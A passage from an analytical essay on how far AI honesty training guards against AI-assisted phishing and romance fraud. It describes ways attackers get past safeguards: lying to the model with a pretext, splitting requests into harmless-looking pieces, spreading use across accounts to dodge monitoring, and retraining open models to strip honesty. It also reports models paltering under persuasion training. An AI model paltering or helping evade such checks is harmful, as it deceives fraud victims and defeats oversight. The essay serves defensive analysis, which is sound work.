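The invented details would have to make the story 3.3 times as persuasive to be worth the risk. An attacker would do much better with a model that left the gaps empty or asked him for the missing facts. If the small models in Braunschweig did drift from their profiles, they may be a real example of invention weakening an attack.

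A truthful model's accuracy gives no advantage to a romance scammer whose invented life nobody can check. A model that kept answering "I don't know" to questions about that life would be a poor choice for him. Truthfulness training should therefore hinder frauds that rely on invented lives more than frauds that rely on facts about the target.

Ordinary users benefit greatly from accurate models, so developers won't and shouldn't make models less accurate to hinder phishers. But a company can't count better accuracy as protection against fraud. If its model now invents fewer colleagues and projects, the company should test it more strictly for misuse.

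### What honesty training leaves untouched

Even a perfectly honest model can help an attacker who supplies the false statement. Suppose that an attacker, before using a pretext on Alex, uses one on the model. He says he works for Northbridge's software supplier and asks for a draft notice about the move. The model has no reason to doubt him and writes what it believes is true. Under Ren and colleagues' definitions, the model is inaccurate but honest, so there is no dishonesty for training to correct.

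Anthropic acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify what users tell it about themselves, and holds that people who lie to get help are at least partly responsible for the harm. That is a reasonable view of blame, but it doesn't make the email less effective. The attacker also doesn't need to lie to the model if he adds the false sender's name himself.

Paltering, which kept GPT-4o somewhat persuasive under its truth constraint, is another gap. If training rewards persuasion, penalties for explicit falsehood might even encourage paltering, because misleading truths are an obvious way to earn the reward. Wei and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened, and a judge that compares each claim with a list of evidence would tend to miss paltering.

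An attacker can also remove a model's honesty by training it further. For their first experiment on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had lost virtually all its safeguards through such training. They describe their truth constraint as a proof of concept that wouldn't necessarily stop a determined attacker.

The trials at the Old Bailey suggest that honesty can be fragile in a model that anyone can retrain. Training on the clean examples had made the prosecutors behave better, but 100 steps of training for persuasion undid much of that improvement, even though nobody was trying to undo it. The models taught by GPT-5.4-mini still behaved better than the others at the same stage, but someone who wants a dishonest model could reward dishonesty directly.

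Like refusals, honest behaviour in the strongest commercial models still gives some protection against misuse, because the developers control who can retrain those models. This protection will weaken as open models improve.

### Refusals, monitoring and a telephone call

Each of the other defences relies on different information, so their failures needn't coincide.

| Defence | What it needs | How an attacker can avoid it |
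|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness training | The model has to state the falsehood itself | Supply the falsehood, or mislead with true statements |
| Refusal training | The request has to reveal the harm | Ask for harmless-looking pieces |
| Account monitoring | The company has to see a suspicious pattern of use | Spread the work over several accounts |
| Verification by the recipient | The recipient has to contact the supposed sender through a known channel | Choose people who are unlikely to check |

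None of the first three defences holds against an attacker who retrains an open model on his own computer.

Refusal training works even when everything in the message is true, because it concerns the purpose of the text, but the model often can't tell what that purpose is. Honesty training doesn't depend on the purpose, but it only helps if the model would have to assert something false. When a model talks to victims directly, one can therefore work where the other fails. For example, a model that doesn't recognize a friendly conversation as a scam may still refuse to say that it is human.

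Monitoring can reveal a purpose that no single request shows. One affectionate message is unremarkable, but the dating-app studio produced them in unusual volume. OpenAI lists monitoring among the measures that complement its rules for models, and accepts that model behaviour alone can't mitigate every risk. However, a company usually needs to see a lot of misuse before it finds a pattern, and some victims will already have lost money by then. Monitoring also requires the company to read or analyse the conversations of many innocent users.

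Verification by the recipient works whoever wrote the message, because it tests the sender's claimed identity, which must be false in every version of the attack. But it is hard to get people to check when, as Levine would expect, a well-researched email gives them little reason for suspicion. Checking every request isn't practical either. If Alex receives 20 requests a day and each check takes three minutes, checking them all would take an hour. A workplace can instead require a call for the few requests that could do serious damage, such as a new bank account for a supplier or a password reset, so that staff don't have to feel suspicious before they check.

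A few careful people can also protect others. Suppose an attacker sends the same story to 20 employees and each has a 10% chance of checking it. If they decide independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one discovers the fraud and can warn the rest. The warning may come too late for those who act at once, and it is less useful if a model has written a different story for each person. In that case, colleagues need to know what the attacker asked for, which will probably be the same in every version.
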